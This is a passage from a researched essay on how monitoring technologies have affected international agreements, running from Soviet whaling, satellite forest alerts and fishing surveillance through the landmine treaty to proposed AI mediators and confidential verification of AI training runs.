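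In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states refuse inspections because inspectors would learn other secrets, but the Soviet whalers refused because they were cheating and would have been caught. Outsiders could not easily have told the two motives apart, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of guilt.

Other countries did suspect the Soviet Union. Scientists who assessed whale numbers for the commission in the early 1960s found the Soviet data so erratic that they ignored most of it. At meetings in Norway in 1960, Norwegian whalers accused the Russians of cheating, but nobody made a formal complaint at the commission, partly for fear that the Soviet Union would walk out. The convention also had no procedure for reporting another member's violations. Better monitoring would have revealed the scale of the cheating, but the commission would still have needed members willing to confront the Soviet Union.

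The Soviet Union's underreporting of its whale catches became known only after the country collapsed. ODU Magazine reports that Alexei Yablokov, a science adviser to Boris Yeltsin, told the American biologist Robert Brownell about it in 1993. Researchers could then correct the record because the whaling industry had kept accurate figures in secret internal reports, according to NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency.

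### Satellite images for sale

Military satellites could photograph almost any country by the 1960s, but their owners kept the pictures secret. The United States began selling images from Landsat, a civilian satellite programme, in 1972. In 1986 France launched SPOT, a commercial satellite with a resolution of ten metres. That April a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and Moscow tried to play down the accident. Governments were no longer the only ones who could see into closed countries, and *More to See and More to Hide* (Wilson, 2021) describes how news organisations broadcast pictures of the plant from an American civilian satellite and from SPOT.

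Competition soon made the pictures sharper and cheaper. The Soviet Union began selling images with five-metre resolution in 1988, and in 1994 the American government let companies build satellites with one-metre resolution. Brown (1994), in *International Peace Through the Free Market*, predicted that even the poorest countries would be able to guard their borders, track arms build-ups and check treaties without a superpower's help. Critics feared that the images would help attackers choose targets. Brown answered that countries had always fought without satellites, and that images would at least force them to fight in the open.

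Brown was right about the market. By 2018 one company, Planet, had about 150 satellites and could photograph the whole Earth every day. In 2019 major news outlets relied on independent experts using satellite images to report on nuclear or missile sites in North Korea, Iran and Saudi Arabia. But commercial satellite images of Russia's build-up around Ukraine did not prevent the invasion of 2022.

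### Brazil's deforestation alerts

Forests offer better evidence than wars, because researchers can compare hundreds of places over many years. In the early 2000s Brazil was clearing more tropical forest than any other country, most of it illegally. Ibama, the federal environmental agency, relied on its own intelligence and on anonymous calls to a hotline, so its officers often arrived after the trees were gone.

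In 2004 Brazil's space research institute, INPE, launched DETER, a system that compares satellite images of the same place on different dates and gives Ibama the coordinates of newly cleared patches. Ibama collected few of the fines it issued, but officers who caught people in the act could seize or destroy their tractors, a loss offenders could not avoid. The tractors were usually gone once the clearing was finished, so DETER helped by letting Ibama detect clearing sooner.

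It is hard to measure how well this worked because Ibama sends officers where people are clearing forest. A simple comparison therefore shows no sign that enforcement reduces clearing. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) solves this problem by using cloud cover. DETER cannot detect clearing under clouds, so a cloudy municipality gets fewer alerts and fewer visits from officers, even if people there are clearing just as much forest. After allowing for rain, temperature and crop prices, the researchers had no reason to expect clouds to affect clearing in any other way.

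The researchers followed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. When clouds covered an extra ten percentage points of a municipality, Ibama issued 5.6 per cent fewer fines there on average, and people cleared more forest the following year. Clearing had no such link with cloud cover in later years or, for the most part, with cloud cover before DETER existed, which supports the method. The researchers estimated that increasing enforcement by half cuts clearing by about 25 per cent, though the usual margin of error runs from about 2 to 50 per cent.

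Assunção and colleagues also estimated that if Ibama had gone on issuing fines at its old rate, people would have cleared 279,000 square kilometres between 2007 and 2016, instead of the 69,500 on the official maps. That seems too high. It implies that Brazil would have lost about as much forest every year as in 2003–04, one of the worst years on record, and that the new protected areas and the soy traders who stopped buying crops from newly cleared land had almost no effect. The finding that enforcement reduced clearing is much more secure. With the same cloud method, Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025) estimate that enforcement based on the alerts also reduced homicides in the Amazon by about 15 per cent.

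The alerts did little to reduce clearing unless the government acted on them. According to *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement*, Brazil gave Ibama more money, staff and training in the system's first years, and the average fine tripled. President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019, dismissed the head of INPE in a dispute over its figures and weakened Ibama. DETER kept sending alerts, but annual clearing on the official maps rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021. After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned as president in 2023 and restored enforcement, clearing fell below 6,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2025.

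INPE's trusted annual measurements of forest clearing, published since 1988, also made an international deal possible. In 2008 Norway pledged up to $1 billion to Brazil's Amazon Fund, with payments that depended on how far clearing had fallen below its past average. Norway suspended its payments in 2019, after Bolsonaro dissolved the committees that ran the fund, and resumed them in 2023.

### Free alerts in other countries

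Global Forest Watch, run by the World Resources Institute in Washington, offers similar alerts free to anyone. Researchers studying 22 tropical countries found that making the alerts available did not by itself reduce deforestation. In Africa, however, the probability of deforestation was 18 per cent below the 2011–16 average in areas where someone had subscribed to the alerts. According to the University of Maryland's summary of the study, this avoided about 495 square kilometres of forest loss a year. The researchers found no robust effect in Asia or South America.

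The African effect was larger in protected areas and in concessions, the land that governments lease to companies, where someone usually already had the authority to stop the clearing. But subscribers chose to sign up for the alerts, so the 18 per cent may include the effect of other efforts, such as rangers that a park agency was also planning to hire.

An experiment in the Peruvian Amazon avoids that problem because the researchers chose at random who got the alerts. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) describes the experiment, which involved 76 indigenous communities. Leaders of the communities' federations watched a public lottery assign 39 of the communities to the programme. Each of the 39 could choose three members to receive monthly alerts, learn to use a mapping app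 and earn money for patrolling. The communities then decided whether to confront the people clearing the forest or call the authorities.

In the first year, communities in the programme lost an average of 8.4 hectares less forest than the others, a reduction of about half. In the second year the difference was 3.3 hectares. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. The researchers found no effect in the half of the communities where past trends predicted little clearing. In the other half the estimated reduction was 22 hectares in the first year, but that too could have been chance.

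The programme combined alerts, training and pay, so nobody can tell how much the satellite images contributed. Residents who weren't monitors became less willing to help protect the forest, apparently because they now saw patrolling as the paid monitors' job. The programme never started in two of the chosen communities because illegal activity nearby made it unsafe for staff to travel there.

### Fishing boats that nobody can see

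Large ships carry transponders that broadcast their identity and position so that other ships can avoid them. Satellites also pick up these signals, and since 2016 the non-profit Global Fishing Watch has used the signals to publish maps of fishing around the world.

In January 2024 researchers from the group reported in *Nature* that these maps missed most of the world's industrial fishing vessels. They used satellite radar, which can detect metal hulls, to find ships in images from 2017 to 2021, then looked for a matching broadcast from each one. Between 72 and 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels had none, many of them around Africa and southern Asia. These boats were not necessarily breaking the law, because many countries do not require fishing boats to broadcast publicly, and some track their fleets through private systems that only officials can see. But outsiders cannot check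 such a fleet, just as other whaling countries could not check the Soviet one.

Two studies that *Science* published together in July 2025 looked for fishing boats in different sets of marine protected areas. One examined reserves that ban industrial fishing. On average, satellites found one fishing vessel for every 20,000 square kilometres, about a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. The other study covered coastal protected areas of all kinds and found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of them. About two-thirds of those vessels did not appear on public tracking systems.

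The studies are compatible because many protected areas allow industrial fishing. Together they suggest that boats mostly stay out of areas where the rules clearly forbid them to fish. Monitoring may be only part of the reason, since governments find it easier to close waters that few boats use, and some of these reserves are remote.

Indonesia provides clearer evidence that punishment works. From late 2014 it barred foreign fishing vessels, banned them from transferring their catch at sea, and seized and sank hundreds of boats caught fishing illegally. Researchers using satellite images and vessel tracks estimated that foreign fishing in its waters fell by more than 90 per cent and total fishing by at least a quarter.

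### Methane leaks and unanswered alerts

Over 20 years, methane warms the planet about 80 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Much of it leaks from oil and gas equipment, and owners can often sell the gas they save. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that about 30 per cent of methane emissions from fossil fuels could be avoided at no net cost. It also estimated that the energy sector's methane emissions were about 80 per cent higher than governments had reported to the United Nations.

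In November 2022 the UN Environment Programme announced a system that looks for large plumes of methane in satellite data and alerts the government and, where possible, the company responsible. By late 2024 it had sent about 1,200 notifications, and about 1 per cent had received a substantive response. By October 2025 it had sent more than 3,500 alerts, and the response rate had risen to 12 per cent. A response does not always mean a repair, but some repairs have stopped large leaks. In 2024, after alerts from the programme, the operator of an Algerian well fixed a leak that had lasted since at least 1999. Each year the leak had been doing about as much damage to the climate as half a million cars.

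The scientists also lost an important satellite. In March 2024 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, launched MethaneSAT, which cost $88 million and measured the total emissions of whole oil and gas fields, including many leaks too small for other satellites to pick out. Its controllers lost contact with it in June 2025 and found that it had lost power. Other satellites still detect large leaks.

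More satellites would do little to deter offenders while authorities leave most alerts unanswered. Suppose satellites detect 90 per cent of violations and the authorities act on a tenth of those. An offender then has a 9 per cent chance of facing action for a violation. Detecting every violation would raise that chance only to 10 per cent, while acting on a fifth of the alerts would raise it to 18 per cent. Better detection mattered a great deal in Brazil because Ibama had officers ready but had not known where to send them.

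A company may gain by fixing a methane leak, while someone who clears forest to raise cattle gains nothing by stopping. Some companies will therefore act on an alert without any threat, but surprisingly few operators respond to methane alerts. Some may not trust the data, and others may decide a repair is not worth the trouble when gas is cheap or there is no pipeline to carry it to buyers.

### How offenders adapt

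Monitoring becomes less reliable as people learn what it misses. Brazil's official annual deforestation maps leave out clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares and do not count clearing of regrown forest. That mattered little while scientists were the main users of the maps, but in 2008 the government began using them to identify and punish landowners.

*Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) compared the official figures with a separate set of global maps. The two showed similar losses from 2002 to 2008, but over the next five years the official maps showed about 5,000 square kilometres a year and the global maps about 10,000. Part of the gap arises because the global maps also count natural losses. The researchers attribute nearly 9,000 square kilometres of it over the whole period to landowners who avoided the official system. The gap was widest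 in prosperous farming areas, where owners could hire mapping experts who knew how the system classified their land.

This weakens the evidence that Brazil's enforcement worked, because Assunção and colleagues measured clearing with the same official maps. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, an earlier version of the study by Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, found that offenders had not simply moved to neighbouring areas, but its test could not detect a switch to smaller plots on the same farm. Brazil still made progress, since even the global maps show clearing at about half its earlier rate. But because of the shift to smaller plots, Norway based its payments on figures that probably overstated that progress.

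Fishing crews can hide by switching off their transponders. Researchers counted more than 55,000 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when vessels seemed to have done this deliberately, hiding up to 6 per cent of the fishing by vessels with transponders. Some captains were hiding from pirates or from rivals who might follow them to good fishing grounds, so a missing signal does not prove a crime. Governments have also exploited gaps in coverage. According to Wilson, India reportedly kept workers at its nuclear test site out of sight when American satellites passed over before its 1998 tests. The satellites then covered the site only once every three days.

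Richards and colleagues recommend sharper satellite images and separate maps for scientists measuring forest loss and officials punishing it. Using separate maps would sometimes require inspectors to ignore the best available evidence. But the researchers could detect the evasion in Brazil only because there was a second set of maps that landowners had no reason to avoid appearing on.

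## The internet, campaigns and the number of new treaties

Public satellite images mostly helped people who already had a job to do, such as forest officers. In the 1990s the internet's admirers hoped it would do much more by letting ordinary people in rival countries talk directly. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, said in 1993 that people in China and Iraq were talking to Americans without their governments knowing. In a prediction archived by Elon University, he suggested that international boundaries might lose their meaning. By August 2000 *The Economist* thought the internet had existed long enough to test such claims, and it doubted the most ambitious ones in *What the Internet cannot do*.

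The New Atlantis quotes the British prime minister Gordon Brown, who said of Twitter, "You cannot have Rwanda again." In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, but the outside world had been warned. That January, three months before the killing began, the commander of the UN peacekeepers, Roméo Dallaire, faxed UN headquarters in New York that an informant had described preparations to exterminate the Tutsi. His superiors forbade him to seize the weapons the informant had told him about.

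Communication technology also made the genocide worse. A Rwandan radio station urged its listeners to kill. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that received its signal with villages where hills blocked it, and attributed about a tenth of the violence to the broadcasts. In 2017, years after Brown's remark, Myanmar's army drove about 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, and UN investigators found that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred against them.

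A more modest claim is that the internet helps citizens' groups push governments to agree to treaties. The usual example is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which keep killing civilians long after a war ends.

### Did e-mail win the landmine ban?

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in October 1992 as a handful of charities and human rights groups. Five years later, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that forbade them to use, make, stockpile or trade the mines. *The Rise of Netpolitik* credits the treaty partly to online coordination and praises the campaign's coordinator, Jody Williams, for using the internet "to maximum capacity".

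In *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999), Williams herself calls the story about e-mail "something of a mythology". The campaign first relied on the telephone, the post and above all the fax machine, which was still new enough that people treated a fax as more urgent than a letter. Faxes were expensive, but most of the early members worked in rich countries and could afford them. The campaign moved to e-mail as it recruited groups in countries that had minefields, and did not complete the change until well into 1996.

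By then much of the work was done. Belgium had passed its own ban in 1995, and in the spring of 1996 the campaign was meeting sympathetic governments in Geneva. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a finished treaty by the end of 1997. According to Williams, even the governments that wanted a ban were horrified, but they had just signed a declaration in favour of one and could hardly refuse.

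E-mail did help the campaign keep more than a thousand groups informed during the last 18 months, and Williams says the campaign often knew of developments before governments did. But the groups used e-mail mostly among themselves, and she attributes their close cooperation with governments mainly to face-to-face meetings. As coordinator, she had reason to stress the human side of the work, but the dates support her account, as do laboratory experiments in which meeting in person raised cooperation far more than written messages did.

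The diplomats' choice of procedure probably mattered more than any technology. Earlier talks on mines had required consensus, so any state that used mines could block a ban. Axworthy's process let willing states write the treaty without the others, and the United States, Russia and China did not join.

The countries that signed gave up less than it might seem. Mines are small, cheap and easy to hide, so inspectors could have done little to stop a determined cheat. The treaty has no standing inspectorate, and members have never used their right to send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator. The campaign has tracked compliance since 1999 in a yearly report, the Landmine Monitor. Such light checks should not have been enough if the signatories had been in a prisoner's dilemma. Most of them evidently thought mines did them little good even if their neighbours kept theirs, much as the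 United States had wanted to stop using CFCs regardless of what other countries did.

The treaty still changed a great deal. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed all their stocks of antipersonnel mines, more than 55 million in total. The United States never joined, but after the treaty it used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and made no new ones.

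The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons copied the landmine campaign's approach and had social media from the start. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the campaign won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, as Williams and the landmine campaign had in 1997. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty. They value nuclear weapons more than landmines, and better organising tools did not make up for that difference.

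### Why five countries left

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They said in a joint statement (2025) that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, and Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Finland would leave on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The exits leave the treaty with 162 members.

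Russia had never joined the treaty, so the five countries had given up a weapon that the enemy they feared was free to use. That seemed tolerable when they ratified, between 2003 and 2012. The war in Ukraine led them to value mines more highly. Dense Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive in the summer of 2023, and the Baltic states now plan a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders. The plan includes mines, which the Baltic states say they would lay only if fighting began.

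The treaty's rules gave them a reason to hurry. A member may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted members to keep their promise when they would be most tempted to break it. This clause prevented Ukraine, which had ratified in 2005, from withdrawing during the war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the Russian invasion. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, find that argument hard to sustain, since the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in December 2025.

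Delval and Rogers attribute the exits partly to Ukraine's example, because the five countries wanted to leave while they still lawfully could. The rule was meant to hold states to their commitments, but it encouraged them to leave before any war started. Without it they might have waited, but their promise would have meant very little if they could leave at any moment.

Better communication could not have kept the five countries in the treaty, because compliance was not in doubt. They left openly, as Japan left the naval treaties in 1934, and the state they feared had never joined. They also did not leave because voters had turned against their governments. Poland's lower house approved the withdrawal by 413 votes to 15, and Finland's parliament by 157 to 18.

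The effects are already spreading. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines, according to Abramson, and in December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the restrictions on where American forces may use them. But most deaths from mines now come from wars in countries that never joined the treaty. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. Myanmar accounted for 1,891 and Syria for 1,602.

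### Phones and violence in Africa and Iraq

The landmine campaigners wanted restraint, but a network is equally useful to people who want to fight. Mobile phones are a good test because in much of Africa they were the first way to talk to anyone far away.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into squares 55 kilometres wide. They used the phone industry's maps to find which squares had mobile coverage and a database of armed conflict to find which had organised violence. Because phone companies do not put up masts at random, the study used three methods. It compared squares with similar populations, wealth and other traits, looked only at the part of the difference in coverage that came from how well each country regulated its phone market, and followed the same squares over three years. Coverage made violence more likely in all three analyses.

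Their explanation is that phones help rebels with a collective action problem of their own. Each fighter takes a deadly risk for a victory that would benefit everyone on his side, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to others. Phones let leaders keep in touch with scattered groups, check that members are doing their part and time attacks together. Bailard (2015) studied ethnic groups instead of squares on a map and found only mixed support for the mechanisms that might connect phones with violence.

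A more basic objection is that databases of violence rely largely on news reports, and reporters hear more from places with phones. In 2016 the political scientist Nils Weidmann compared press reports from Afghanistan with military records and argued that better reporting could explain much of the apparent effect. Hollenbach and Pierskalla defended their result in a reply the following year. The size of the effect in Africa remains in doubt.

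In Iraq, phones had the opposite effect. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, used Iraqi phone network records from 2004 to 2009 and found that insurgent violence fell when an area gained coverage, both across whole districts and around individual masts. Civilians could report insurgents without being seen visiting a police station, and American and Iraqi forces could listen to the insurgents' calls.

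Insurgents have disagreed about phones. Shapiro and Siegel point out in *Coordination and security* that rebels in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that failed to keep their networks running. The Iraqi rebels may have valued their own calls without realising how much their neighbours' calls were harming them.

The two findings are compatible if the effect of phones depends on who can use them better. In Iraq a rich army had interception equipment and tip lines ready. Pierskalla and Hollenbach accept that phones could help peacekeepers and governments in the same way, but say such efforts had been rare in Africa.

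### A social network and protest in Russia

Peaceful protest also depends on coordination, because people are much safer protesting in a large crowd than alone. In *Liberation Technology*, the economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei tracked mobile phone coverage and protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. They found that phones helped people mobilise during economic downturns, which gave them more to complain about and less to lose by missing work.

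The most convincing evidence on social media comes from *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), in which Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's dominant social network. Simply comparing cities would be misleading, because lively, discontented ones might both use social media more and protest more. But VK's founder, Pavel Durov, started it while studying at St Petersburg State University, and its first users were students there, who then recruited friends at home. A city that happened to send a few more students to the university in Durov's years than in the years just before or after therefore got VK earlier, for reasons unrelated to its politics.

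The researchers used these accidents to predict VK's spread in 625 cities, then looked at the protests that followed the disputed parliamentary election of December 2011. Where VK had 10 per cent more users, a protest was 4.6 percentage points more likely, and 19 per cent more people took part. VK mainly helped people who already wanted to protest find each other. It did not seem to turn people against the government, as support for the government was, if anything, higher where VK was more popular.

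Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, presumably because the two groups could not easily organise together. This is a problem for Dertouzos's idea of people talking across hostile borders. China has blocked Facebook since 2009, and Russia has blocked it since March 2022. Most citizens of the three largest military powers therefore no longer share a social network, and a movement for restraint would have to start separately in each country.

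Governments can also ignore large protests. On 15 February 2003 millions of people in hundreds of cities, many of them alerted by e-mail and websites, marched against the planned invasion of Iraq. The invasion began less than five weeks later. In 1982, without the internet, about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. No freeze followed, though historians still disagree about how much the movement influenced Reagan's later willingness to negotiate.

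### Mobile internet and trust in government

Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya measured a slower effect in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021). They combined maps of 3G mobile networks, the first to make the internet practical on a phone, with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They could compare 2,232 regions as the networks spread, so they did not have to compare countries as different as Norway and Nigeria.

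On average, approval of the government fell as mobile internet arrived. It fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the government censored the press. People seem to have been learning accurate information, because news of real corruption, such as the leaked Panama Papers, raised perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as 3G coverage grew, and anti-establishment populist parties gained votes while other opposition parties did not.

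Falling trust could weaken treaties at several points. A government must usually persuade a legislature to ratify, and the American Senate requires a two-thirds majority, so just over a third of the senators can block a treaty that most of the country supports. If the evidence that a rival is complying comes from spies or secret satellites, voters have to take officials' word for it. A treaty also lasts only if the next government wants to keep it, and a party that won office by attacking the previous leaders' judgement has a reason to attack their agreements too.

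The Netherlands shows how this can happen. In 2015 a popular website, GeenStijl, and two campaign groups collected more than 400,000 signatures, enough to force an advisory referendum on the European Union's association agreement with Ukraine. In April 2016, 61 per cent of voters rejected it, on a turnout of 32 per cent. The Dutch government ratified the agreement the next year, after the other members had agreed a text stating that it did not promise Ukraine membership or military help. The agreement dealt with trade and political ties, not restraint, but a disarmament treaty would be open to the same kind of campaign.

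The three economists' results do not directly concern treaties, so linking approval ratings to ratification is an inference. The effect may also run the other way, because citizens who distrust their leaders are more likely to ask whether those leaders are breaking an agreement. Soviet whaling would have been much harder to hide from a public with phones and a free internet.

### Counting the agreements

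If each new technology had made restraint easier, the number of agreements might be expected to rise after each one. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, an average of about seven a decade. The count begins 130 years before the telegraph, in the year of the Peace of Utrecht, which required France to demolish the fortifications of Dunkirk while British officers watched.

With an average that low, the effect of any one technology is hard to see. If agreements came at random, a typical decade would have four to ten. A technology that raised the rate by a quarter would add fewer than two agreements in ten years, too few to distinguish from chance. The political scientist Sarah Kreps compiled data on arms control agreements since 1945, mainly to explain why some have much stricter checks than others. Because the data start in 1945, they can't be used to compare the periods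 before and after the arrival of the telegraph or radio.

Environmental agreements are much more numerous. A database run by Ronald Mitchell at the University of Oregon lists more than 1,300 among several countries and 2,200 between two, including protocols and amendments. New agreements among several countries became far more common after 1945, peaked in the 1990s and have since become rarer.

Treaties in general show a similar slowdown. In *When Structures Become Shackles* (2014), the legal scholars Joost Pauwelyn, Ramses Wessel and Jan Wouters counted about 35 new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN secretary-general in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the first decade of this century.

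| Technology | When it spread | Agreements in those years | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Telegraph** | 1844 to 1914 | Bans on a few weapons at The Hague, but no limits on armies or navies | Rivalry between the great powers |
| **Radio** | 1920s and 1930s | Naval limits in 1922 and 1930, which had lapsed by the end of 1936 | The cost of the First World War, then new governments in Japan and Germany |
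| **Spy satellites** | From 1960 | Limits on long-range missiles from 1972 | Nuclear parity and the cost of more missiles |
| **Internet** | About 2 per cent of people online in 1997, about two-thirds in 2024 | Chemical weapons, nuclear tests and landmines between 1993 and 1997, and fewer major treaties since | The end of the Cold War, then renewed rivalry |

The burst of new treaties in the 1990s came while almost nobody was online, and treaty-making slowed as billions of people connected. This counts against the optimists' view, but it does not show that the internet caused the slowdown. Political changes explain the 1990s burst well enough, and they explain the recent losses of nuclear treaties better than the internet does.

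The counts also depend on the number of countries, not just on how much they cooperate. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, so the number of possible pairs of members has grown from 1,275 to 18,528. Treaties between two countries should have multiplied even if no pair became more cooperative. Treaties that need everyone's consent may have become harder to reach, because each new member is one more government that can object.

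Success can also reduce the count. Once nearly every country has joined a ban on chemical weapons, nobody needs to negotiate another, and members continue the work through amendments and decisions. Only some databases count an amendment as a new agreement. Withdrawals do not change the number of new treaties, so the landmine treaty adds one agreement to 1997 whether it has 166 members or 162.

Governments have also moved to arrangements that nobody has to ratify. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters argue that much cooperation now takes place through guidelines, regulators' networks and other informal means, and that formal treaties have lost ground to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) describes the same shift in American policy under George W. Bush, who preferred voluntary guidelines to new conventions for stopping the spread of weapons. Faster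 communication may well have made such arrangements easier to run. If so, counts of treaties would miss that contribution.

Bush intended to cut American nuclear forces without a treaty, and put the cuts into one in 2002 only because Russia insisted. Otherwise, the United States might have made the same cuts informally, and the total would have been one agreement lower.

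## Whether advanced AI would make restraint easier

The internet's admirers expected peace to follow once people in rival countries could talk, while AI's advocates make a more specific case for tools that would do particular jobs. Obadia imagines agents that "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf". Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a bargain that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies with AI. Forethought expects competition to push AI developers to move as fast as they can, and thinks better tools for coordination may be "close to necessary" for getting through the arrival of powerful AI safely.

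### What the tools would do

Forethought describes an AI mediator that privately interviews each member of a group of 3 to 300 people, maps where they agree and disagree, and proposes a statement or a next step. It then revises the proposal until as many people as possible accept it. For harder bargains, each party would have its own AI delegate. The delegates would deal with a neutral system that receives everyone's private limits and searches for terms that every party would accept.

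These AI tools would serve the same purposes as telegrams, conferences and hotlines, but a trusted AI mediator could also use information that the parties want to hide from each other. It might propose an option neither side had considered, such as mutual restraint, which Nicholson's 1903 list of railway options did not include.

The parties could still lie to the mediator, and Forethought concedes that "impossibility theorems" make this worthwhile in some cases. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known one in 1983. Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's valuation can each be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each party knows only its own figure. A sale would benefit both whenever the valuation exceeds the cost, but the seller gains by exaggerating the cost and the buyer by understating the valuation. Without an outside subsidy, even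 the best possible mediator can complete the sale only when the valuation exceeds the cost by at least a quarter. It misses about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, although these are the least valuable and make up only about 16 per cent of the total gains.

A more intelligent mediator cannot escape this result if it has to rely on what the parties tell it, but one that could check their claims against evidence might. In 1904 Japan could not have convinced Russia of its army's quality without revealing its plan of attack. It might have shown the plan to a system that kept it secret and reported to Russia only that the odds were about even. But Russia would have had to trust the system, and a government's willingness to fight is harder to document than the quality of its army.

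Arbitration would work in a similar way. Before signing an agreement, the parties would confirm the AI system's interpretation of it. In a dispute, the system would collect documents, question both sides and explain its decision. It could then release money that the parties had deposited in advance, and either side could pay for an appeal to a human. Such a deposit would have strengthened the 1936 broadcasting convention, which allowed arbitration but set no penalties. Deposits would work best when the stake is money, because a state cannot easily hand over its missiles in advance.

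Krier also hopes that agents will help scattered people organise. If a factory proposed to emit more fumes, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition at once and state the payment they would accept. By contrast, the landmine campaign took years to build its network by telephone, fax and e-mail.

| Tool | What it extends | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediators and delegates** | Telegrams, conferences and hotlines | The parties may still bluff |
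| **Automated arbitration** | International courts | Nobody can force a powerful state to obey |
| **Agents that build coalitions** | Campaigns by fax, e-mail and social media | They can also serve cartels and plotters |
| **Confidential verification** | Satellites and on-site inspectors | Rivals do not yet have a sealed system they could trust |

Krier admits that his scheme needs a state to enforce it. If a delivery company's agent agrees to pay residents for driving past their homes and the company then refuses, a court must make it pay. He accepts that a government can always break its own promises, because no higher authority can enforce them, but he argues that open records and automated audits would make breaking them more politically damaging. That may work on a government that faces voters and judges, but it would do much less between rival states, where the commitment problem has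 caused the most trouble. He also says that nobody can put a price on risks such as an engineered plague, and leaves their prevention to the state.

### How confidential verification would work

Confidential verification means letting a trusted system see a secret and report only whether the secret's owner is keeping the deal. Nuclear inspectors have tried this without AI. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, began designing equipment to check plutonium from dismantled warheads. The instruments would take the secret radiation measurements behind a barrier and show the inspectors only a green or red light. The project ended in 2002, and the parties never used the system.

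An AI auditor could replace such a fixed measurement with something that reads records and asks questions. Daley proposes a useful test case. The United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation, where a training run is the long calculation that produces a model. Combining his case with Forethought's sketch, the checking might go as follows:

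1. The two governments agree on the auditor's software and on its questions, such as whether any undeclared run exceeded the limit.
2. They install it on a sealed computer, whose chips issue a cryptographic certificate showing which program is running.
3. The inspected country loads its records, including an inventory of its AI chips, logs of their use and digital fingerprints of each model at stages of its training.
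4. The auditor asks for anything that seems to be missing. It also repeats randomly chosen pieces of the calculation to see whether they produce the recorded results.
5. It gives both governments the same short report, with its answers and any sign that someone restricted its access or tried to mislead it.
6. It deletes the records.

The auditor would need to check only a sample. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that AI chips save occasional traces of their work for inspectors to examine. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000.

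If confidential verification worked, it would reveal only whether a state was complying, which would remove the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman think has prevented most arms control. In 1932 Britain refused inspections that would have exposed its low stocks of war material. A sealed auditor could have confirmed that British forces were within the limits without revealing how far below the limits they were.

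### What is still missing

The sealed computer is not secure enough yet. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server chips. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted the keys that certify which program is running, which would let an attacker forge that certification. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a government would have if it held the computer used to inspect it. The parties could guard the computer jointly or keep it in a third country, but then they would have to move their secret records there.

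An honest auditor can also be wrong, because it judges only the records it receives. A government could give it a complete and accurate account of nine data centres and leave out the tenth. Satellites, electricity records and chip sales would have to reveal the missing one. Daley thinks they have a fair chance of doing so, since a large training cluster needs power, cooling and thousands of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain.

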